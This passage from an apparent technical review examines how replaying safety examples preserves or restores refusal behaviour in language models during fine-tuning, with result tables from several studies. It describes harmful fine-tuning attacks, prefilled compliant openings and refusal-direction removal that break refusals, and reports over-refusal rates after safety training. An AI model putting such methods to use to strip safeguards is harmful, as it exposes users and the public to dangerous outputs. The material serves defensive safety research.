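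Buzzega and colleagues designed DER for streams with no clear division into tasks, so they recorded logits at many points during training and used reservoir sampling to choose which to keep. A trainer preserving alignment can record all the logits from the finished aligned model. Logits take up much more space than text. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 250 refusals of 100 tokens each produce 800 million logits, or about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per logit. That is manageable, but the trainer could instead keep a copy of the aligned model and compute the logits when needed.

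In the image-classification tests, DER and DER++ outperformed the alternatives in almost every setting. Plain replay also did better than many methods that were more elaborate. Methods that constrain gradients, such as GEM and A-GEM, seemed less effective than DER.

### Generating the old data

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, returned to Robins's problem of missing data with better tools. They paired a solver, which does the task, with a generator, which learns to produce inputs like those in the training data. When a new task arrives, the old generator makes imitation inputs and the old solver labels them. A new solver trains on the new examples and the imitations together:

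$$L(\theta_i) = (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + r\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

S is the solver, G_{i−1} the generator from the previous stage, D_i the new task's data, ℓ the loss on one example, and r the share of generated examples. A new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs so that it can produce inputs like those from both tasks at the next stage.

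On a series of digit-recognition tasks, generated images preserved almost all of the accuracy on earlier tasks. Random-noise images labeled by the old solver did not help. Random inputs had been enough for the small binary patterns of early pseudorehearsal, but replay on harder problems evidently needs inputs that resemble the real ones. Accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.6% across a chain of five networks, each trained on its predecessor's output, so copying errors barely accumulated. Handwritten digits are an easy case, though, because generators of the time could already imitate them closely.

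A language model can both perform the tasks and generate its own rehearsal data. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained a small GPT-2 model to answer questions and, after a special marker, to write whole training examples, each with a context, a question and an answer. Before each new task, the model generates examples of the earlier tasks, equal in number to some fraction of the new data. The trainer discards malformed examples, about 1% or less, and mixes the rest into the new data.

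Sun, Ho and Lee tested this on three tasks (sentiment classification, a form of grammatical analysis and restaurant-booking dialogue), training on them in all six possible orders. The table gives the final score averaged over tasks and orders. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks and stores no examples.

| Method | Average score |
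|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 39.3 |
| EWC | 47.0 |
| GEM, memory equal to 5% of the new data | 42.8 |
| LAMOL, 5% generated examples | 74.9 |
| LAMOL, 20% generated examples | 79.7 |
| Same training, 5% real old examples | 79.4 |
| Same training, 20% real old examples | 81.0 |
| All three tasks together | 81.5 |

GEM used about as much old data as training with 5% of real examples, but it used that data only to constrain updates, which barely helped. Training on the real examples recovered almost everything that had been lost. Generated examples worked slightly less well than real ones, though the difference shrank with more generated examples.

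Earlier tasks also became diluted in LAMOL's replay data. If the generator imitates its most recent training mixture and replay is 1% of each mixture, the first task makes up 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues addressed this by giving each task its own marker, so the model could write equal numbers of examples for each. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), larger models later wrote their own rehearsal data without such special training.

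Replay also made the order of the tasks matter less. The average score after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 24.7 to 62.9 depending on the order, but with 20% generated examples it stayed between 78.4 and 80.7. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) has since applied this kind of factorial experiment to replay for safety.

### Replay in larger language models

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) argued in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* that a model needs very little replay to keep its old abilities. They taught T0, a model trained on 50 datasets of tasks phrased as instructions, eight new tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and writing haiku. With no replay, T0 lost its ability to do tasks it had never trained on. Replaying 0.25% of the old data kept that ability almost stable, and replaying 1% kept it fully stable. After all eight tasks,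 the 11-billion-parameter version retained 99.8% of the performance it could reach by training on each task separately.

These percentages are shares of the old data, not of the training mixture. Scialom and colleagues counted 100,000 examples for each old dataset, so 1% is 1,000 examples from each of the 50. Those 50,000 old examples are mixed with about 100,000 new ones, which gives a mixing ratio r of roughly a third. Even at the 0.25% setting, r is about 11%. The result is still impressive, especially for the tasks that were never rehearsed, but it does not show that a mixture with 1% safety data would preserve alignment.

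Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan attributed T0's stability to pretraining rather than to its size or instruction training. French describes a similar result from the 1990s, in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had been pretrained on random samples from a highly regular domain, probably because new items then resembled what it had already learned. Pretraining does not eliminate forgetting, though. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy on grade-school math by 32.5 points. Choosing training examples by their gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

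OpenAI had meanwhile used replay in the opposite direction. When it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, alignment was the new task and general language ability was the thing at risk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares plain reinforcement learning with a version that mixes in pretraining data. The mixed version maximizes

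$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

where J_RL is the reinforcement-learning objective and γ sets the weight on ordinary text prediction. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the added term was there to repair lower scores on public language benchmarks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also treats alignment as the new task, but protects the older abilities by projecting gradients.

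### Safety alignment as the first of two tasks

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of these methods on alignment. Its setting is a hypothetical company that aligns a model, which is the first task, and then fine-tunes it on data a customer uploads, which is the second.

Task one was safety training of the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. Task two was either SST-2 (sentiment classification, 5,000 examples), GSM8K (grade-school math, 5,000) or Python programming (10,000). In the poisoned condition, harmful requests with harmful answers replaced 10% of the customer's data. All training used LoRA and made three passes over the data. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests,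 and Llama Guard 3 judged the responses.

Three of the six continual learning methods, DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning, kept a buffer of safety examples equal to 5% of the task data (250 examples for SST-2 and math, 500 for programming). Refresh Learning replays the buffer but makes the model partly unlearn each batch before learning it. EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) used no safety examples during fine-tuning. LwF keeps the model's internal activations on the customer's data close to those of the aligned model. MagMax merges weights after training, keeping the larger of the alignment change and the task change for each weight.

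These are the results with harmless customer data, in percent. The task columns give the share of math problems solved, sentences classified correctly and programming problems solved.

| Method | Math ASR | Math solved | SST-2 ASR | SST-2 correct | Code ASR | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
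| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

All three methods that use a buffer brought ASR below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues rank DER first overall, but on harmless data A-GEM looks at least as good. Its ASR was never more than one percentage point higher than DER's, and it scored better on all three tasks. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the programming test, for example, DER solved 31 of the 164 problems and A-GEM solved 34.

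The experiments on poisoned data kept DER, A-GEM and LwF and added three existing defenses. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the task data, SafeLoRA edits the LoRA update after training, and Lisa, described earlier, alternates between safety and task data.

| Method | Math ASR | Math solved | SST-2 ASR | SST-2 correct | Code ASR | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 20.1 |
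| SafeInstr (plain mixing) | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 94.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 94.3 | 1.7 | 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 94.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.3 |

A-GEM did much worse here. The gradients from harmful examples directly oppose those from the safety examples, and A-GEM only removes this conflict without training on the refusals. DER kept its attack success rate low. Lisa's was slightly lower on math and programming, but Lisa also reduced task performance somewhat.

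Plain mixing is underrated in this comparison. It removed more than 90% of the ASR that ordinary fine-tuning produced on each task, and its task scores were as good as DER's or slightly better. Storing logits, as DER does, lowered ASR by a further 3.5 points on math and 5.5 on programming, but only half a point on SST-2. Alssum, Itani and colleagues did not test plain mixing when the fine-tuning data was harmless, which is the most common case, so their results don't show whether DER has any advantage there.

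Plain mixing did far better in *Unforgotten Safety* than in the SPARD comparison, but the two differed in models, harmful examples, amount of safety data and training settings. The replayed examples in *Unforgotten Safety* also came from the dataset used to align the model, which few people outside the model's developer could access.

The LwF figures may be unreliable. LwF has the same ASR, to the decimal, on harmless and poisoned data for all three tasks, which is hard to explain except as a copying error. Its ASR jumped to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the math data. At 30%, the ASR was 4.8% for DER, 7.1% for Lisa and 59.9% for LwF.

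DER was the most consistent method in further tests on math. With 10% harmful examples, cutting its buffer from 250 safety examples to 50 raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. On Mistral-7B, its ASR was 7.1%, compared with 19.5% for Lisa and 83.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but solved only 21.0% of the problems, compared with DER's 32.6%.

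DER and Lisa also refused many harmless requests that sounded harmful. After poisoned fine-tuning, DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of them, depending on the task, and Lisa refused between 8.5% and 23.5%. With ordinary fine-tuning the rate was about 1%, but only because that model answered nearly every request. Alssum and colleagues suspect that the extra safety data caused the over-refusal. Their description of DER's buffer mentions only unsafe prompts and refusals, which is consistent with that explanation. However, they give no refusal rate for the aligned model before fine-tuning, so some of the over-refusal may have already been present.

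### Where the comparison with older tasks breaks down

Storage is rarely a constraint for safety data, though continual learning methods are designed as if it were. Ten thousand prompts and refusals take up a few tens of megabytes at most, so a company that has them could replay them all. It would use fewer to save training time or limit over-refusal. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has none of the original safety data, so GEM and A-GEM have no stored examples to check updates against. DER is easier to adapt because the aligned model can supply logits for any substitute prompt.

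Continual learning methods also assume clear boundaries between tasks, an assumption that does not carry over well. In *Unforgotten Safety* one task ends before the other begins, but the requests that a deployed model receives are not so clearly separated. GEM's original formulation labels every input with its task. A user who asks for a program that steals passwords will not label the request, which is both a coding task and a safety case.

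The tasks in the older benchmarks are also compatible. A network can learn to read a rotated 3 without misreading an upright one, so in principle it can do every task perfectly. Poisoned data, however, trains the model to comply with prompts similar to those the safety data trains it to refuse. No setting of the weights can fit both, and the trainer wants the model to fail at the poisoned part of the second task. A method that scores well because the model retains everything it was trained on would be the wrong choice.

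Finally, continual learning normally tests old tasks on new examples of the same kind as those in the buffer. But people who want harmful answers will look for wording unlike that in the buffer. Alssum, Itani and colleagues tested on benchmarks separate from their training set, but both consisted mainly of direct requests, so the low ASRs are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

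## How few safety examples are enough, and why

In tests on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, mixing in safety data at ratios between 1% and 10% has prevented much of the damage that fine-tuning does to refusals, as long as the safety examples suited the model. Restoring refusals after fine-tuning has damaged them takes even less data, and researchers have done it with between one and 50 examples. This is probably because refusal depends on a narrow part of what a model computes. Other aligned behavior may not depend on such a narrow part.

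### Early evidence

The idea that a few percent is enough dates from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added safety examples to ordinary instruction data. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer. Alssum and colleagues take from this work the rule of thumb that up to 5% is enough to maintain safe behavior and that more can cause over-refusal. But Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues started from LLaMA, which had no alignment training, so they measured how much safety data it takes to teach refusal alongside other instructions, which may differ from the amount needed to preserve it.

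In the same year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo would preserve its alignment. The resulting model was less harmful than one fine-tuned without the safety examples, but more harmful than the model before fine-tuning.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Teaching a language model to handle images requires further training, which can weaken its refusals. The paper's dataset, VLGuard, pairs images and instructions with safe responses. Models became much safer and lost little helpfulness, whether VLGuard was part of the vision-language training or was used in a short round afterward.

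### Doses mixed into the task data

Three later studies give more precise figures. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful requests after fine-tuning, with and without safety examples. The studies use different tests and judges, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Study | Model | Task data | r | Unsafe without | Unsafe with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Math, 10% harmful | 1.0% | 76.7 | 3.5 |
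| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Math, 10% harmful | 2.9% | 76.7 | 2.4 |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Math, 10% harmful | 4.8% | 76.7 | 2.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Seven harmless tasks | 1.0% | 20.2 | 7.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven harmless tasks | 1.0% | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Seven harmless tasks | 1.0% | 78.8 | 37.8 |
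| Fang and colleagues | OLMo2-7B | Five harmless tasks | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Five harmless tasks | 10% | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Five harmless tasks | 10% | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Five harmless tasks | 10% | 45.5 | 13.7 |

In the first three rows, which are for Dark Experience Replay (DER), most of the benefit came from the first 50 safety examples, even though the task data included 500 harmful ones. Lisa's attack success rate (ASR) followed a similar pattern, at 3.1% with 50 examples, 1.6% with 150 and 1.8% with 250. These examples came from the model's own alignment data, which is about as suitable as safety data can be.

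Zhang and colleagues drew their safety examples at random from Aegis, a public safety dataset. At one safety example for every hundred task examples, a run on grade-school math included about 72 of them, enough to lower Llama3's ASR from 31.0% to 5.4%. The same ratio helped Qwen2.5 less, and when the examples came from BeaverTails, another public dataset, it raised Llama3's average ASR to 59.2%. It is therefore hard to judge whether a given ratio is enough without knowing what the examples contain.

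With r = 0.1, all four models ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning. Their original shares of harmful responses were 0.6% for OLMo2, 3.7% for Llama3, 12.4% for Qwen2.5 and 37.3% for Mistral. The safety data included what Fang and colleagues call difficult examples, which pair a refusal with a prompt that the aligned model had answered unsafely. When they left these examples out for Llama3, the share of harmful responses was 5.0%, not much better than the 6.3% with no replay. Much of the benefit of adding 10% safety data thus came from teaching the models to refuse prompts they had previously answered unsafely.

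None of the three studies separates the share of safety data from the number of different safety examples. When Alssum and colleagues went from 50 examples to 250, both increased. A trainer with 50,000 task examples can't tell from these figures whether to add 50 safety examples or 500.

### When more safety data makes things worse

Fang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 0.3 on OLMo2 and Llama3, and judged 0.1 sufficient. On the WildJailbreak test, that ratio lowered OLMo2's share of harmful responses from 2.9% to 1.7% after training on grade-school math, and from 3.0% to 1.4% after training on harder math problems. At higher ratios, the share rose again in most cases. As the ratio approached 0.3, Llama3's share rose from 0.9% to 8.1% with grade-school math and from 0.6% to 4.5% with the harder problems.

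The larger amount removed most of the extra safety Llama3 had gained from replay. But at 8.1%, Llama3 was still safer on this test than before fine-tuning (10.5%), and much safer than after training on the same math problems without safety data (22.9%).

Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise, which blurs the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. They did not test this, and noise alone doesn't explain the pattern. Random samples from one dataset have about the same proportion of bad examples at r = 0.3 as at r = 0.1. Good and bad examples would both triple, so there is no obvious reason for the bad ones to start having a larger effect than the good ones.

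A change in the makeup of the safety data would explain the result better. Fang and colleagues aimed for half difficult examples and half easy ones, which the aligned model had already answered safely, but only where they had enough difficult ones. With 7,168 training examples, r = 0.1 requires about 358 difficult ones and r = 0.3 about 1,075. They had generated 19,456 prompts before filtering, and unsafe answers typically made up less than 10% of the data. Suppose that 600 difficult examples remained for Llama3. That would be more than enough for r = 0.1, but only 28% of the safety data at r = 0.3. The rest would be the model's own earlier answers, which pull it back toward its original behavior, and its original score on WildJailbreak was 10.5%. However, the model would still see more difficult examples at r = 0.3 than at r = 0.1, so this explanation works only if their proportion matters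 more than their number. Repeating the test with a fixed proportion of difficult examples would show whether it is right.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the proportion of safety data in fine-tuning on grade-school math. A little Aegis data lowered ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suggest, also without testing it, that the model overfits to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples. That explanation seems less likely for Fang and colleagues' results, because their data covered 38 topics. More BeaverTails data made the models steadily less safe, which is unsurprising because even 1% of it had done harm.

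We can mostly set aside two other explanations. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a higher r also meant less task data, but that should have reduced the erosion. Chance is also unlikely, because at r = 0.1 the standard deviation between repeated Llama3 runs on grade-school math was only 0.2 percentage points, averaged over the tests. However, runs with Aegis data varied by 4.6 points, so results at other settings may be less stable.

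### Repair with ten examples, or one

Repairing a model after fine-tuning has taken the fewest safety examples. In both Llama and Qwen models, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair used batches of eight and five passes through the data, so 50 examples took 35 weight updates, compared with 1,250 for the fine-tuning that had broken the refusals.

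The repair made the model refuse harmful requests again, but it did not undo all the damage from fine-tuning. For the Llama model with 256 examples of extra refusal training, full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the repair raised it only to 32.7%.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the dose to a single example. They started with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and searched for the example that would best repair a model without damaging its new skill. In slightly simplified notation, the search solves

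$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \beta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here w marks which candidates to use, θ₀ is the aligned model, θ* is the fine-tuned model, and θ(w) is the repaired model, produced by training θ* on the chosen candidates. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the aligned model did. The second is small when it handles the task as the fine-tuned model does. The third, weighted by β, keeps the search stable.

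The best-performing example paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal that advised the user to follow security guidelines. Zhang, He and colleagues trained each broken model on this single example for ten passes, making one update per pass. The table gives ASR in percent on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
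|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Dialogue summaries | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 |
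| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 |

Mistral answered 16.4% of these requests after repair, compared with 23.6% before any fine-tuning. Each model returned to its own starting level or slightly below. The models also kept their new skills, with scores on dialogue summaries changing by at most 0.3 points. Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made almost no difference to the result after repair.

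Zhang, He and colleagues used ten safety examples for GPT-4.1 rather than one, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten. After they had fine-tuned the model on harmful data, ten safety examples also brought its attack success rate (ASR) down from 96.4% to zero.

The choice of safety example mattered, but less than one might expect. After harmful fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to 95.2%, training on a single refusal of a malware request lowered it to 16.4%. Using a single refusal of a privacy-related request instead lowered it to 1.2%, and using three refusals of very general requests, such as how to cause damage, lowered it to 0.3% or less. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably lowered task scores.

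Training on refusals alone can make a model refuse harmless requests too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three models trained this way were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten steps, and two others within 30. The one-shot models can't have been refusing everything, because their scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. But neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang, He and colleagues tested their repaired models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal usually appears first.

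### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

A few examples can break a model's refusals as well as repair them. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on just ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to between 72% and 79%. Any explanation of why ten safety examples can restore refusal should also account for this result.

One such explanation is that alignment mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their unaligned base versions, one token at a time. They took harmful requests x with harmful answers y and computed, at each position t,

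$$d_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

For both Llama and Gemma, aligned and unaligned models given the same partial harmful answer differed greatly in their next-token predictions over the first few tokens, and much less after that. Once an aligned model has started to comply, it continues much as an unaligned model would. As Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50%.

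They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. Human writers rarely produce demonstrations that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning seldom teaches a model to do this. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

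Safety training hardly needs to teach a model how to continue a refusal after the opening words, because the model already learned this in pretraining. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the test requests. When Qi, Panda and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%.

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the opening. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time after a refusing start and 90% of the time after a compliant one. If q is the probability of a refusing start, then

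$$\text{ASR} = 0.01\,q + 0.9\,(1-q)$$

When the probability q that the model starts with a refusal is 0.99, the attack success rate is about 2%. When q is 0.2, the rate is 72%, even though the way the model continues after each kind of start hasn't changed. Training only has to make the refusing start likely again to undo the damage, and training on a single refusal does this directly.

Harmful fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the aligned model's predictions differed most from the new data. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

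### Different refusals push the weights in similar directions

Even if refusal depends on the opening, a single question about security checks might be expected to restore refusals only for similar questions. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that it does more because the gradients of different safety examples largely agree. They broke the gradient of each weight matrix into components, ordered by size, and measured how much of the total the largest k account for:

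$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where σ_i is the size of component i. Out of several thousand possible components, the top 20 accounted for 86% of the total in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen2.5. A gradient like this is called low-rank. They then compared the main directions of the gradient from the chosen example with those of the average gradient over all 256 candidates. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

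These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. For any weight matrix, the gradient from one example is a sum of one simple component per token, so a 40-token example has at most 40 components, whatever its topic. The overlap score is also high whenever a small set of directions fits inside a larger one, which is likely when the single example is part of the average.

Changing the weights directly was a more convincing test. Zhang, He and colleagues added only the top 20 components of the safety gradient to the broken models, and with suitable scaling this restored safety to about its earlier level. At less than about 0.8 times the standard correction, the attack success rate stayed fairly high, and above 1.2 times the model started to reject harmless requests.

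They also offer a theorem on why the number of repair steps need not grow with the size of the model. Let H be a matrix that bounds the curvature of the safety loss L, ℓ the largest curvature in any direction, and k the effective number of curved directions, so that the total curvature is at most ℓk. One update with learning rate η then gives

$$L(\theta_{\text{new}}) \le L(\theta) - \eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\ell k\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

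where g is the gradient. If η is at most 1/(ℓk), the last term cancels at most half of the improvement. Zhang, He and colleagues also assume that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is well above its minimum L*, in the sense that ½‖g‖² is at least μ(L − L*) for some constant μ. Each step then multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most 1 − μη. The number of steps depends on k, ℓ and μ but not on how many weights the model has. In line with this, repair took no more than ten passes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

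The theorem concerns only how fast a model learns the safety example. It doesn't prove the surprising part of the result, that learning to refuse one request makes the model refuse others.

Guo and colleagues provide a comparison that the gradient measurements lack, estimating the curvature of the loss for both refusals and science questions. The most curved direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. This supports the idea that refusal is unusually concentrated, but the difference could also arise because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do.

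If refusal is this narrow, it may be possible to restore it without training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal and writing it back into the fine-tuned model's weights. This is the reverse of a known attack that disables refusals by removing that direction from the weights.

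### The refusal signal survives

Guo and colleagues argue that ten safety examples can be enough because they don't have to teach the model which requests are harmful. In their account, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely in place and disrupts only the connection between that recognition and the output.

To test this, they looked inside the Llama model with about 10,000 examples of extra refusal training, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates an internal state. Normally only the state after the last layer is converted into scores for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the answer forming. At each layer ℓ, Guo and colleagues computed the margin

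$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t\in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t\in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

where z_ℓ(x)_t is the score of token t as the first token of the response, R is a set of tokens that begin refusals and C a set that begin compliant answers. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

In the aligned model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never overtook it.

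The logit lens is only observational, so Guo and colleagues also intervened using activation patching. They replaced the fine-tuned model's state at one layer with the aligned model's state from the same prompt. Patching deeper layers had a larger effect, and patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. Patching the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model turned the aligned model's margin negative.

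The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about where the difference between the two models arose. The model computes its next-token scores directly from the final state, so replacing that state should transfer nearly the whole difference, whatever its origin. The weaker effect of earlier patches is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers turned a refusing state into a compliant one. But those layers could also use the states of the prompt's tokens, which Guo and colleagues had not replaced.

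They also found that forcing responses to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, reduced ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in this model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 refusal examples. They take this as further evidence that knowledge of what to refuse had survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar effect from base models without alignment training, so a model can finish a refusal started for it without having any tendency to refuse on its own.

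Fast repair fits the view that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning, but a base model might learn to refuse about as quickly. Training a base model on the same ten examples would show how much of the speed comes from what the fine-tuned model has retained. Neither repair study includes that comparison.

Two results still support the view that a refusal signal survives fine-tuning. The logit-lens result shows the signal directly. In the repaired models, 50 refusals restored refusal almost completely but general knowledge hardly at all, which would have been unlikely if fine-tuning had erased both.

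### Little resistance from harmless data

The case for using few safety examples also depends on what those examples have to counteract. Guo and colleagues showed with low-conflict Alpaca examples that refusals can collapse without strong conflict. If harmless task data did consistently push against refusal, a small share of safety data would be at a steady disadvantage.

If the weights mostly drift instead of moving steadily away from refusal, an occasional safety example may be enough to bring them back. For harmful data, however, Zhang, He and colleagues found that the main directions of the safety gradient were nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradient, so their one-example repairs are weak evidence of how many safety examples a poisoned mixture would need.

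### Larger models and other values

All the mixing results in the table come from models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The repairs of GPT-4.1 and Llama 2 70B suggest that very little safety data can restore refusals in larger models, but they don't show how much would have prevented the damage. The best mixing ratio could stay the same as models grow, or it could fall if larger models learn more from each example. Guo and colleagues also tested only in English, and both repair studies tested mainly with direct requests, so a repaired model might still comply with a jailbreak.

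A larger gap is that nearly all these experiments measure refusal. An aligned model should also be honest, admit uncertainty and weigh a user's interests, and few of these habits depend mainly on how a response begins. A model can flatter a user or hide a mistake at any point in an answer, so there is no single opening for a safety example to restore. The explanations for why ten refusals are enough therefore give no reason to expect that ten examples of honesty would be enough.

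Even for refusals, a very small number of safety examples may not restore the model's original behavior. Zhang, He and colleagues show how three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to a question about making a pipe bomb. The original refused and explained that such devices are illegal and extremely dangerous. The fine-tuned version gave instructions. The repaired version apologized in one sentence, then told the user to follow safety guidelines, nearly repeating the example used to repair it. A test of attack success rate (ASR) scores the original and repaired versions' responses the same.

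## Choosing which safety examples to replay

Badly chosen safety examples can make a model less safe than adding none would. When Zhang and colleagues added one random safety example for every hundred task examples, data from Aegis lowered Llama3's average attack success rate across seven harmless tasks from 20.2% to 7.5%, but data from BeaverTails raised it to 59.2%. Qwen2.5 and Mistral also became safer with Aegis and less safe with BeaverTails.

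The mixing ratio and training settings were the same, so the difference must come from the examples. A trainer who tested only the new skill would probably miss the difference, because task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

### Why BeaverTails did harm

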